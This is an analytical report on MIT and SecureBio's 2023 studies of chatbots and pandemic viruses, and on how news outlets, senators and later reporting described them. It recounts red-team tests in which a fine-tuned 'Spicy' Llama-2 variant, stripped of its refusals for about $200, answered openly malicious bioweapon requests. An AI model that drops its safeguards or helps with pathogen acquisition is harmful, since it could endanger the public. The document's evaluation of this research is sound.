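# Media coverage of MIT's 2023 studies on chatbots and pandemic viruses

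## What the two MIT papers tested and claimed

In June and October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a nonprofit called SecureBio posted two short papers on artificial intelligence and biological weapons. Both examined whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, could help people obtain a virus able to cause a pandemic. Both were preprints, posted before any journal had peer reviewed them. The June paper was *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, where "dual-use" describes knowledge that can be used for good or harm. The October paper, *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), focused on models that anyone can download and alter. Whether reporters covered the findings accurately depends on details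 that rarely fit into a headline, such as who took part and how far they got.

### The researchers and their terms

The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who leads the Sculpting Evolution group at the MIT Media Lab, is the senior author of both papers. Before turning to pandemics, he became known for his work on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a whole wild population. MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt* credits him with the first account of how to build them with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He also co-founded SecureBio. GESDA's *Kevin Esvelt*, a profile from a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, lists him as a co-founder of the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on checking orders for synthetic DNA.

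Esvelt's concern is older than the two papers. In a white paper that SecureBio's *Find out more* presents as the nonprofit's founding framework, he urged governments to prepare for a time when thousands of people could each start a pandemic. Gopal and colleagues repeat that paper's estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers may already have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. In 2023, the group wanted to know whether LLMs would extend that ability to everyone else. The question has since become a large part of SecureBio's work. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that its AI team, which builds tests of models' knowledge and capabilities in biology, tripled its headcount in 2025.

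A chatbot is a product built on an LLM. Its developer normally gives it safeguards, meaning training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. The model itself consists of weights, the numbers that turn a question into an answer. Some companies keep the weights private and offer the model only through a service they can monitor. Others publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, to add knowledge or remove the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models, and that developers cannot recall weights they have released.

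A potential pandemic pathogen is a microbe thought able to spread widely among people and cause serious disease. The University of Central Florida's safety page *Category 2* (2025) reproduces the US policy definition, which requires that the microbe be "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in a human population."

The experimental design terms that matter most for judging the papers are "control group" and "uplift." A control group consists of comparable participants who do the same task without the LLM, for example with only web search. Uplift is how much better people do with an LLM than with the other resources they would have had. An experiment without a control group can show that a chatbot gave an alarming answer, but it cannot measure uplift.

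### The June paper: an hour in a classroom

The June paper came out of "Safeguarding the Future", a non-laboratory MIT course that Esvelt teaches with the journalist Michael Specter, who is also a co-author. The following year's syllabus, MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2024), has one session on biotechnology and others on nuclear game theory, energy, surveillance, mental health and how to communicate technical subjects. Esvelt and Specter also want their students to act on what they learn. In the next year's syllabus, MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025), they list class exercises that become manuscripts and get coverage in *Science* as an example of a worthwhile project.

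In the 2023 exercise, non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three or four. They had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic, and could use several chatbots as well as search engines. No control group did the same task without chatbots, and nobody kept detailed records of the sessions. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the information the groups collected came from chatbots, from search engines, or from what members already knew.

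The chatbots named four viruses: the 1918 pandemic influenza strain, a form of H5N1 bird flu that scientists had modified to spread more easily between mammals, the smallpox virus, and the Bangladesh strain of Nipah virus. Their answers also covered laboratory methods, suppliers, and where a person without the skills might look for help.

Of the four viruses, Gopal and colleagues considered only smallpox especially likely to cause a pandemic if someone released it deliberately. The group, which includes Esvelt and the June paper's first author, Emily Soice, set out its reasoning in October. Descendants of the 1918 virus still circulate, so most people carry some immunity to it. Smallpox is a real danger, in their view, but its large genome and the difficulty of assembling it put it largely out of reach of anyone but a state. Research programs that look for new pandemic viruses in nature,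 or create them in the laboratory, had not yet produced a credible example, and the group counts the published bird-flu experiments among those programs. They do not discuss Nipah by name, but apart from smallpox they saw nothing in the scientific literature that was particularly likely to start a new pandemic.

The June paper's strongest claim rests on this point. According to the abstract, LLMs "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" as soon as somebody credibly identifies them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. According to the body of the paper, chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through" causing a pandemic, and the methods section describes the study as a qualitative classroom exercise.

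Strictly speaking, these statements are compatible. The abstract makes a forecast that depends on someone first identifying a virus that would really spread, while the body describes the chatbots of mid-2023. But a reader who stops at the abstract sees only the forecast, presented as something the results suggest. Nine to twelve people gathered those results in an hour. The exercise did not test whether a novice could carry out any of the advice, or even tell the good advice from the bad. It is thin support for a claim about wide access, and the authors come close to admitting this in their own label for the study.

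Their policy proposals were fairly modest. They wanted third parties to evaluate LLMs before release, developers to remove harmful material from the training data, and DNA suppliers to screen every order in a way that others can verify. They also wanted screening to cover DNA used by contract laboratories and automated "cloud" laboratories. The case for screening does not depend on the forecast about LLMs, since screening would hinder a trained virologist with bad intentions as much as an amateur with a chatbot.

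### The October paper: one model with and without its refusals

A company can respond to an alarming chatbot answer by improving its safeguards. In October, Esvelt's group asked how effective those safeguards remain once the company has published the model's weights. They used Llama-2-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, which they describe as the largest open-weight LLM of the time. They compared the standard chat version, which they called "Base", with "Spicy", a variant that other developers had already fine-tuned to answer anything and that the team fine-tuned again on published virology papers.

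Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people from MIT and Greater Boston through professional networks for a hackathon. Some knew no biology, but others were graduate students in synthetic biology, though not in virology, so the study did not test only novices. Participants spent one to three hours trying to work out how someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus and use it as a weapon. They put their questions to both models, used whichever answer they preferred to frame the next question, and searched the web for papers that the models suggested.

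Participants had to play a "compulsively forthright" bioterrorist and announce in their prompts that they meant to kill people, though no real attacker would be so candid. The researchers wanted to imitate a future model whose safeguards work. Safeguards in 2023 were so weak that a model would often give sensitive information to anyone who asked politely, but even such a model would refuse a request with an openly murderous purpose. Base's refusals therefore represent the well-guarded future model, and Spicy's answers represent the same model after someone has tampered with it. The experiment did not test how much more a future model would know, and the researchers say that they extrapolate.

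They chose the 1918 virus, which scientists reconstructed from synthetic DNA in 2005, because it killed 50 to 100 million people but poses little danger today. They put the chance that it would fail to spread at about 95 percent because of immunity in today's population. The only source they give for that figure is conversations with virologists, immunologists and epidemiologists. If the virus did spread, they expected enough deaths to make help with it a fair example of what an LLM should withhold.

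Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely and sent only openly malicious requests. Base almost always refused these, while Spicy nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics or the law. All but one of the participants reported that Spicy was much more helpful, as would be expected given Base's refusals.

The team measured progress by privately mapping several routes to the virus, listing the key facts each one required, and checking the chat logs against that list. No participant gathered enough information to complete any route, but one came very close. The team wrote that this person may have fallen short only because Spicy gave poor information at a critical moment. Several others learned enough to conclude that someone with suitable laboratory skills could obtain the virus.

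In the abstract, the team summarized this result by writing that Spicy gave some participants "nearly all key information needed to obtain the virus." The wording is defensible, but it is the most favorable description that the body of the paper allows, and the abstract omits that nobody succeeded. The team had good reason to withhold the checklist and detailed logs, which might guide an attacker. Without them, outsiders can't judge how close those participants came to having all the key information and must rely on the team's own scoring.

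The researchers also tested Spicy themselves, asking it directly for each fact that participants had missed, and it could supply every one. They report that Spicy can take a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided that the user can recognize and ignore its mistakes. That is a large proviso, because the researchers already knew the route and which answers were wrong, whereas the participants lost a good deal of time to invented citations and false facts. One participant wrote that the papers the models named were often fake, though still a useful place to start looking. The researchers' tests establish that the model contained the information, but the hackathon tested whether beginners could get it out, and they could not in the time available.

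The evidence on the cost of removing safeguards is much firmer, because it needs no control group and does not depend on anyone's estimate of the danger from the 1918 virus. The authors estimate that renting the computers to train Llama-2-70B from scratch would cost an individual $3 million to $6 million. The fine-tuning that removed its refusals cost about $200, and the extra training on virology papers about $20. Together, these two steps cost less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for training the original.

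The paper accepts that everything the participants learned was already online or in print, but argues that an LLM works as a tutor. It summarizes papers, suggests search terms and draws up a budget, which lets a person judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. People already use LLMs for things they could have looked up, because it is easier, and the paper predicts that this ease will change the behavior of malicious people too. The prediction is psychologically plausible, but the experiment could not test it because every participant had both models and the web. Critics emphasized the lack of a group with the web alone.

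The paper's conclusions extend beyond Llama-2. In the abstract, the authors write that releasing the weights of advanced models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded," will spread knowledge sufficient to acquire pandemic agents. This conclusion rests on two claims. The first, which the paper demonstrates, is that people can cheaply undo the safeguards on published weights. The second is that later models will know more and make fewer mistakes, which the authors infer from the past pace of improvement in AI. They are more cautious about the models of the time, which they say had arguably not yet reached the point at which open release does more harm than good. The publication list in SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* gives the paper a revised title, with "future" added before "large language models".

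The authors proposed making developers who release a model's weights, or fail to keep them secure, liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set threshold of deaths or economic damage, no matter who caused it. Developers would have to carry insurance, with premiums that rise with the model's biological capabilities. The authors cited nuclear power as a precedent, since plant owners are liable for damage regardless of fault. They expected the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, to place liability on the unknown person who had altered the model.

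Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, funded the October paper. According to Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, it had begun funding Esvelt's biosecurity research in 2019. Coefficient Giving (2025) is the same organization, renamed that November.

### What an accurate news story could say

- In the June exercise, chatbots gave non-scientists the names of four viruses and some guidance on obtaining them, all within an hour. Nobody obtained a virus or tried to.
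- The June authors' statement about wide access is a prediction. It applies once someone credibly identifies a virus likely to cause a pandemic. Of the four that the chatbots named, the group saw only smallpox as such a threat, and judged it largely out of reach of anyone but a state.
- The October team showed that about $200 of fine-tuning removes the refusals from Llama-2-70B, and that the altered model then answers openly malicious requests.
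- None of the 17 October participants, some of whom had biology training, learned enough to obtain the 1918 virus. One came very close.
- Neither paper measured uplift, so neither can support a claim that chatbots helped people more than a web search would have.
- The October authors' main warning concerns future open-weight models, and they reached it by extrapolation.

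## What news reports said, compared with the papers

News outlets picked up the June paper within days and were still citing it in the fall. The October paper got far less attention. Most reports got the basics of the June exercise right: students without a science background, one hour, and four viruses. The errors were mostly about what the students achieved in that hour, and they were worst in headlines and opening lines.

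### The first reports, in June 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, sent out one of the earliest accounts, *AI Safety Newsletter #10*, on June 13. The newsletter said that LLMs could already give non-experts detailed instructions for creating pandemic pathogens. A few paragraphs later it gave the main caveat, that the chatbots could not yet supply everything a person would need, and added that the researchers did not credit the companies' safeguards for this. It left out the researchers' own explanation. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failure mainly to limited public knowledge of viruses that could start a pandemic, and less to the models or their safeguards. A reader of the newsletter would expect a more knowledgeable LLM to close the gap, but according to the paper, what is missing is a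 suitable virus.

The journal *Science* covered the paper the same week, in an article by the reporter Robert F. Service. MIT News, the university's press office, summarizes the article in one sentence, quoting a warning that AI could help "somebody with no science background and evil intentions" to "design and order a virus" capable of starting a pandemic. Vox also quotes the article, in which Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, said that "we need better controls at all the chokepoints." These two quotations are not enough to judge whether Service included the paper's caveats.

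Axios covered the MIT exercise for a general audience on June 16, as one item in *Another AI threat*, a bulleted briefing on AI and bioterrorism. The briefing has some of the better context in the early coverage. Axios warned that identifying or designing a virus on a screen is different from making it in a laboratory and releasing it successfully, and that step-by-step laboratory instructions were not yet available for viruses capable of causing a pandemic. It also reported that many leaders in the life sciences considered AI threats a distraction from more ordinary failures during COVID-19, such as uneven access to health care and poor distribution of vaccines. Its account of the exercise is weaker. Axios called the participants undergraduates and credited the chatbots with information that few experts have.

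Business Insider followed almost at once with a story that credits Axios and also quotes the paper. The headline of Business Insider India's version, *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023), is the least accurate of the June coverage, and it also says that the students "could spread" these pathogens. The article itself is more careful. The only virus it names is smallpox, which is not a new pathogen, and it says that chatbots cannot yet help someone without expertise wage biological warfare.

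Business Insider's story left out some qualifications. Researchers had told Axios that AI might make it possible to create antibodies from scratch by about 2025, which Axios called "a big maybe." Business Insider reported, without that caveat, that experts said such antibodies could offset the threat. It also said the viruses the chatbots suggested would do widespread damage because they spread easily and few people are immune. According to the paper, the chatbots made that case only for smallpox and rated the other three viruses as much less certain threats.

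Kelsey Piper's article for Vox came out the following week, and a blog reposted the text on June 22. Piper (2023), in *How AI Like ChatGPT Could Be Used To Launch the Next Pandemic*, quoted the abstract's list of what the chatbots had done but added that ChatGPT's instructions were "probably far too incomplete" for anyone but a virologist to use, at least so far. Her main argument was that Google makes it moderately hard to learn how to commit an atrocity, even though the information exists online, and that chatbots might remove that obstacle.

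This is a reasonable worry, but the MIT exercise is poor evidence for it, because the students could use search engines on their own devices while they questioned the chatbots. Piper did not mention this, and neither did the Center for AI Safety, Axios, Business Insider or any of the later stories on the June paper discussed below. It is probably the most important omission in the coverage, because the students' access to search engines makes it hard to tell whether the chatbots made any difference.

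The AI news site The Decoder devoted an article to the exercise, headlined *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*. The headline presents this as a finding of the study, and the first sentence attributes the research to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities." The body correctly describes a classroom exercise at MIT, lists the chatbots the students used, quotes the paper at length and explains its proposals for testing models and screening DNA orders. It also keeps the "if" in the paper's warning that many more people could become able to kill tens of millions. But it never mentions that the chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic, so nothing in the article corrects the headline.

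### The policy press in the fall

By September, articles about regulation were using the exercise as an opening anecdote. *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers*, on the website of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, is a reprint of an article that the Washington newspaper Roll Call published on September 12, 2023. Most of it covers how Congress and the European Union planned to regulate AI. The first few paragraphs are about the study, and they open with the statement that students untrained in science "could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour."

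In the next paragraph, the students learn to "reverse engineer" candidates such as smallpox. This looks like a garbled version of "reverse genetics," the paper's term for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Smallpox is also a bad example, because the paper describes it as out of reach for non-scientists. The article accurately quotes the paper's summary, including the phrase "threatens to allow," but omits all of the paper's stated limits on its results.

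Science|Business, a news service on European research policy, published the most balanced account, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit that November. It called the chatbots' instructions incomplete in its opening line. It quoted the abstract's forecast that LLMs "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" but immediately added that the chatbots had missed key steps and that existing immunity might prevent a virus such as the 1918 influenza from causing mass disease today.

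The article also quoted people who disagreed about who might benefit from a chatbot's help. Nazish Jeffery, a bioeconomy expert at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that the public would. "An average person does not have the necessary lab knowhow," she said, and acquiring it takes years. Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who builds AI tools for biological design, thought that both chatbots and tools like his were "some way off" enabling pandemics. He worried less about high school students than about scientists with doctorates who could use AI to move into unfamiliar fields. The article gave the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which failed in a 1993 anthrax attack even though it had a trained virologist. Crook's concern is quite different from the one in the June paper, and the MIT exercise could not have tested it because the groups excluded people with graduate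 training in science.

Esvelt told Science|Business that people would strip the safeguards from any large open model "within days" of its release, and that companies such as Meta should be partly liable for what followed. Both points became central to the October paper.

### Sparse coverage of the October paper

Esvelt posted a thread about the October paper on October 30, 2023. Web searches turn up two press reports, both from specialist AI sites, and none from a large news organization, although a full search of newspaper archives might find others. Much of the discussion took place on forums and personal blogs, including a LessWrong thread and the post *Public Weights?* by jefftk (2023), a SecureBio employee who liked much of the paper but thought its message was unsettled.

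The Decoder's *Open-source language models could simplify bioterrorism, study finds* has a more cautious headline than the site's June story. The article reports the costs of fine-tuning correctly and explains the authors' argument that an LLM can act as a tutor even when the information is already public. But it misreports the central result, saying that several participants came very close to their goal, when Gopal and colleagues wrote that one did.

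The Decoder also reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus was alarmed, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that people overstated the risks of open models and that the greater danger was a few corporations controlling AI. The geneticist Nikki Teran suggested not releasing the weights at all. The Decoder presented her as an outside commentator, but the paper's acknowledgments thank her in particular for comments and suggestions.

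DailyAI published the second report, *Could releasing LLM weights lead to the next pandemic?* (2023), on November 1. It raised the objection that people "could have just Googled it," though a little more slowly, and left open whether the experiment was a real warning or "fear-mongering." It also said that "the participants" had obtained nearly all the steps needed to recreate the virus, but according to the abstract, only some of them obtained nearly all the key information. Neither site mentioned that the 1918 virus would probably not spread today.

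### The claims checked against the papers

| Outlet | Claim | In the paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | LLMs can give "detailed instructions" for creating pandemic pathogens | Chatbots pointed to detailed published protocols. Students had no time to ask for guidance through one. | Overstated |
| Center for AI Safety | Security protocols would not flag the equipment | The equipment is common. The discussion of screening concerns DNA and biological samples. | Not in the paper |
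| Axios | The participants were "undergraduate students" | "Non-scientist students and instructors" | Unsupported, and omits the instructors |
| Axios | Chatbots gave information "not commonly known among experts" | The protocols were "the same ones that an expert would identify." | Not in the paper |
| Axios | A virus on a screen is not a virus made and released | Nobody did any laboratory work. | Accurate |
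| Business Insider India | Students came up with "new pandemic pathogens" | All four viruses were already in the scientific literature. | Wrong |
| Business Insider India | Chatbots cannot yet help a non-expert wage biological warfare | They "cannot yet walk non-experts through" reliably causing a pandemic. | Accurate |
| Piper | The instructions are probably too incomplete for non-virologists | The authors agree that chatbots fall short, but mainly blame the lack of a suitable virus. | Fair, with a different reason |
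| The Decoder, June paper | Chatbots "allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses" | AI "threatens to allow" untrained people to acquire known viruses. Nobody created one. | Wrong: a warning reported as a finding |
| The Decoder, June paper | The study came from "Cambridge and Harvard Universities" | The authors list MIT, Harvard, SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation. Cambridge is the city in Massachusetts. | Wrong about Cambridge |
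| Heinrich Böll Foundation | Students "could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour" | They collected information on four known viruses, none "especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic." | Wrong |
| Heinrich Böll Foundation | The students wrote the study | Esvelt conceived it and drafted the text with help from GPT-4. All five authors edited it. | Misleading |
| The Decoder, October paper | Several participants came very close | One came very close. | Wrong |
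| DailyAI | The participants got nearly all the steps | Some got nearly all the key information. | Overstated |

### Where the errors began

Several of these mistakes have no basis in the June paper. Nothing in it describes the viruses as new. The closest passage reports that chatbots repeated mutations that scientists had already published. The reference to a nonexistent Cambridge University study probably comes from the list of affiliations, where "Cambridge, United States" follows the names of the MIT departments. That error is embarrassing but does little harm, since it does not change what a reader believes about the risk.

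Calling the participants "undergraduates" does slightly more damage, because it makes them sound less capable and the chatbots more powerful. The word appears in both Axios and Vox but not in the paper, so the two reporters may have had a common source, such as an interview or a press contact. Two of the authors list addresses at MIT's business school and Harvard's Graduate School of Design, which suggests that the class was not limited to undergraduates. The paper calls the students "highly intelligent." In its summary of the Axios story, MIT News repeated the phrase "undergraduate class" and the claim about information unknown to most experts.

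Soice and colleagues share responsibility for the more serious exaggerations. A reporter who relied on their paper's discussion section could have written The Decoder's headline in good faith. In that section, they write that students "can use LLM chatbots to walk them through" identifying and acquiring known potential pandemic pathogens. This present-tense claim comes shortly after their statement that chatbots cannot yet walk non-experts through causing a pandemic. The two are compatible if acquiring a virus and starting a pandemic are separate achievements, but the students did not acquire anything either.

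Roll Call's word "design" has a similar origin. According to the methods section, the groups asked chatbots to guide them through the "conception, design, and acquisition" of agents likely to cause a pandemic. The reporter described this assignment as if it were the result. Roll Call and Business Insider also quoted the paper's statement that its results "demonstrate" that AI can worsen catastrophic biological risks, which is a strong verb for a classroom exercise without detailed records.

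Only one of the reports on the June paper described here, leaving aside the article in *Science*, quoted the abstract's boldest sentence, the forecast of wide access. That report, in Science|Business, kept the condition that someone must first identify a suitable virus. Reporters made more use of the abstract's previous sentence, which lists what the chatbots did in one hour, using the verbs "suggested," "explained," "supplied" and "identified." Piper quoted the list nearly whole, and The Decoder paraphrased it. The list reads like a series of completed steps toward a weapon. Each item matches something in the body of the paper, but the list leaves out what the chatbots got wrong and how doubtful most of the viruses were as pandemic threats.

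The October abstract caused a similar problem by leaving out that everyone fell short, and DailyAI also dropped the abstract's word "some." The Decoder may have written "several" because it misread the discussion section's statement that several participants "made impressive progress."

Condensing a story could also remove its reporter's caveats. The blog that reposted Piper's article put a digest at the top. The digest omits her warning that the instructions were incomplete and shortens the paper's "four potential pandemic pathogens" to "four pandemic pathogens" inside quotation marks.

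### Corrections

A check of the stories at Axios, Business Insider India, The Decoder, Science|Business and the Heinrich Böll Foundation found no correction notices. The Decoder's June headline and its reference to Cambridge University were still online in August 2026. The check did not cover the originals in *Science*, Vox and Roll Call or on Business Insider's US site, which could carry notices that the reposts or reprints lack.

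The Center for AI Safety came closest to publishing a correction. In spring 2024, after other groups had run controlled experiments, its *AI Safety Newsletter #33* returned to the MIT study and described the finding more modestly, saying that chatbots could help users "access information about biological weapons." Critics had objected that the same information was available in textbooks and online, which the newsletter called "a fair criticism." It said the important question was how much risk an AI system adds to what already exists, and that the chatbots of the day were "not clearly a biosecurity threat."

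## Traces of the coverage in Congress, later reporting and opinion polls

Two US senators cited the June paper 16 days after it was posted, and a Senate press release described it about four weeks later. These documents are the best evidence that the study reached people with political power. They show that someone in each office knew of it, but it is harder to establish whether the study changed what the senators did, because other people were giving Congress similar warnings at the same time.

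### The letter to the Government Accountability Office

On June 22, 2023, Senators Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Gary Peters of Michigan, both Democrats, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, to assess the harms of generative AI. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2023), they wrote that AI "could help create chemical and biological weapons." They cited three sources for this claim in a footnote: a story in The Verge about AI and chemical weapons, a preprint on LLMs that carry out scientific research, and the June paper.

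The senators therefore cited the paper rather than a news story about it, although more than half of the letter's 30 footnotes refer to news or magazine articles. Their staff may have first heard of the study from *Science* or Axios, which had both covered it by then. If so, the letter did not repeat the coverage's exaggerations, because "could help create" is milder than most of that month's headlines.

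Biological weapons were also a small part of the request. The senators wrote more about scams, deepfakes, harm to children, the treatment of low-paid data workers and data centers' energy use. They did not mention biology in any of their 13 questions, the last of which was about risks that could lead to injury, death or human extinction. The Hill left biological weapons out of its short report on the letter.

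GAO carried out the review in several parts. In the fall of 2024, it published a report on how companies build and train generative AI, which it described as the second in a series. Biometric Update, a trade news site, traces that report to a request from Peters and Markey. The part closest to the senators' last question, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came out in April 2025. In its summary, GAO warns that unsafe systems may enable "malicious behavior" and that generative AI may raise national security risks, but it does not mention biological weapons. When Senator Markey's office (2025) welcomed the report, the senator talked about the environment. That July, GAO (2025) addressed a third report to both senators, on federal agencies' own use of generative AI.

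### The Markey-Budd bills

On July 18, 2023, Markey and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, announced two bills. One would have required federal health-emergency officials to monitor how AI could help someone develop new pathogens and to report on the risks, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). The other called for a public health strategy on AI threats.

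Budd's press release, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, cites two studies as background. The second, "conducted by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology," supposedly found that LLMs "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses highlighted as pandemic threats."

Crediting students is misleading, since Esvelt drafted the paper, but the word "develop" is a more serious mistake. Most readers would take it to mean making a new virus or altering an existing one, whereas the chatbots named only known viruses. "Found" is also wrong, because the closest match in the paper is the abstract's forecast of wide access, which depends on someone first identifying a suitable virus. Budd's office seems to have reduced that condition to "highlighted as pandemic threats" and presented the forecast as a result.

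The release also misdates the first study, on AI-designed chemical weapons, to 2019. The journal published it in 2022. Like the release, Roll Call credited the MIT study to students when it covered the subject that September. The newspaper reports on Congress, so it may have picked up the mistake from Budd's office, though the two could have made it independently.

Senator Markey's office (2023) announced the bills the same day without mentioning the MIT study, referring only to "increasing warnings" about AI and weapons. The senators evidently did not need the study to make their case. Four organizations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, had already endorsed their bill on risk assessment. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who sponsored the House version, had urged the White House to address AI's biosecurity risks in October 2022, eight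 months before the paper appeared.

Neither bill has become law under its own name. The Senate sent the risk assessment bill to its health committee on July 19, 2023, according to *S.2399* (2023) in ProPublica's database of legislation. The bill's page at The Lobby News, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), still listed no further step in April 2026. The House version went to a health subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *US SB2399* (2023).

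Part of the proposal advanced further in another bill. On July 20, two days after the announcement, the Senate health committee approved a renewal of the main US pandemic preparedness law. Senator Markey's office (2023) reported that the renewal included language drawn from the risk assessment bill that directed the National Academies to study AI's health risks. Committee approval is an early stage, but the speed suggests that the senators had settled much of the substance before they announced their bills.

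Markey and Budd reintroduced the strategy bill in February 2025. This time Markey's office used Budd's background text. Its release, *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), repeats the sentence about MIT students almost word for word and adds a *Wall Street Journal* report about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The error had lasted 19 months, and Markey's office, which had once cited the paper correctly, was now repeating it. The passage does not mention the controlled experiments that other groups had published in the meantime.

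### Amodei's testimony and other warnings

A week after the senators announced their bills, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave Congress a more alarming account. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on July 25, described six months of tests that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. The tests examined whether AI could supply the harder steps in making a biological weapon, which involve knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said that current AI systems could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably." Extrapolating, he saw a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them within two to three years.

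Amodei did not cite the June paper. The only outside support he mentioned for his biological warning was testimony from that March by Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation. Anthropic's tests must also have started months before the MIT paper came out.

Amodei's claim went beyond what the MIT exercise could show, because he was talking about information that a search engine would not provide, and the students had search engines at hand. He gave his findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders had even less to check than they did with the MIT exercise. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for this, but Congress had to take the company's word.

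Amodei's warning gave reporters a simpler story than the MIT class did, with a named executive, a public hearing and a deadline. Fox News ran it the day after the hearing. Kasperowicz (2023), in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, used "grave threat" in the headline and did not mention MIT. Anyone who became worried about AI and biological weapons that summer could easily have got the idea from Amodei.

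Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most prominent researchers in AI, linked to the June paper in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for the same hearing. He presented it as a case of non-experts coaxing GPT-4 into giving "advice to design pandemic-grade pathogens." This repeated the mistake about design, so journalists were not the only people who read too much into the paper.

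Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, may have picked up the phrase. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he opened by saying that people are gripped by the image of a machine out of control, "potentially creating diseases, pandemic-grade viruses." He added that the witnesses' written statements, which he had read, reinforced such nightmares. The June paper uses "pandemic-class," so Bengio is the likelier source of the wording. This is a faint trace at best, since Blumenthal said he was describing fears he had heard from the public.

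On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that addressed biological risks, among many others. The October paper had just appeared, almost certainly too late to affect it. A week later Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the order before a subcommittee that Markey chaired. In *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD* (2023), he cited Anthropic's testing program and its warning to senators. He also called early studies by nongovernmental teams "quite worrying," based on briefings he had received. Esvelt's group could have been one of those teams, but Inglesby did not name them in that passage.

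### The New York Times and the 2023 demonstration

By 2026, Esvelt was better known for other work. That April, Gabriel Dance of The New York Times wrote about more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper, several of them Esvelt's. His article, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), reports that leading chatbots had discussed dangerous pathogens, toxins and ways of spreading them. It does not mention either of the 2023 papers.

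The Times recounts a different episode from 2023, in which Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, put the unassembled biological ingredients in test tubes, and packed them in a box. A colleague took the box to a White House meeting on biological risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) identifies the colleague as Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Bloomberg reports that the chatbot gave Casagrande the recipe, whereas the Times reports that Esvelt asked for it.

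This demonstration is easy to confuse with the June paper, because both involved Esvelt and ChatGPT in the first half of 2023. In the demonstration, an expert asked the questions and prepared real materials, while in the MIT class people without scientific training asked the questions and nobody obtained anything. A reader who merged the two events would believe that untrained students had acquired the ingredients of a pandemic virus. The Times calls the chatbot's instructions accurate but doesn't explain who checked them. Even if they were accurate, an expert's success is little evidence of what a beginner could do.

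The evidence of influence on the White House is also stronger for the demonstration than for either paper. Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the demonstration to April 2023, and the episode's description credits it with alerting officials to the danger. That was about two months before the June paper, so their concern cannot have started with the paper or its coverage.

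The Times gave skeptics more room than most 2023 stories had. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic." Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, compared a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur could not take apart and put back together, though he too worried about experienced people using AI. The Oxford researcher Oliver Crook had made a similar point to Science|Business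 in 2023, but most coverage of the June paper was about amateurs.

The excerpt from Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* on the MIT Media Lab's website lacks much of this balance. It keeps the demonstration and Esvelt's examples but leaves out the companies' replies and all the outside experts.

### Opinion polls

Opinion polls are the weakest evidence of influence. A search for polls from 2023 to 2026 found only one that asked about AI and biological weapons, although others may exist. The polling firm Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 US adults online from September 6 to 11, 2025, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, published the results in *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025).

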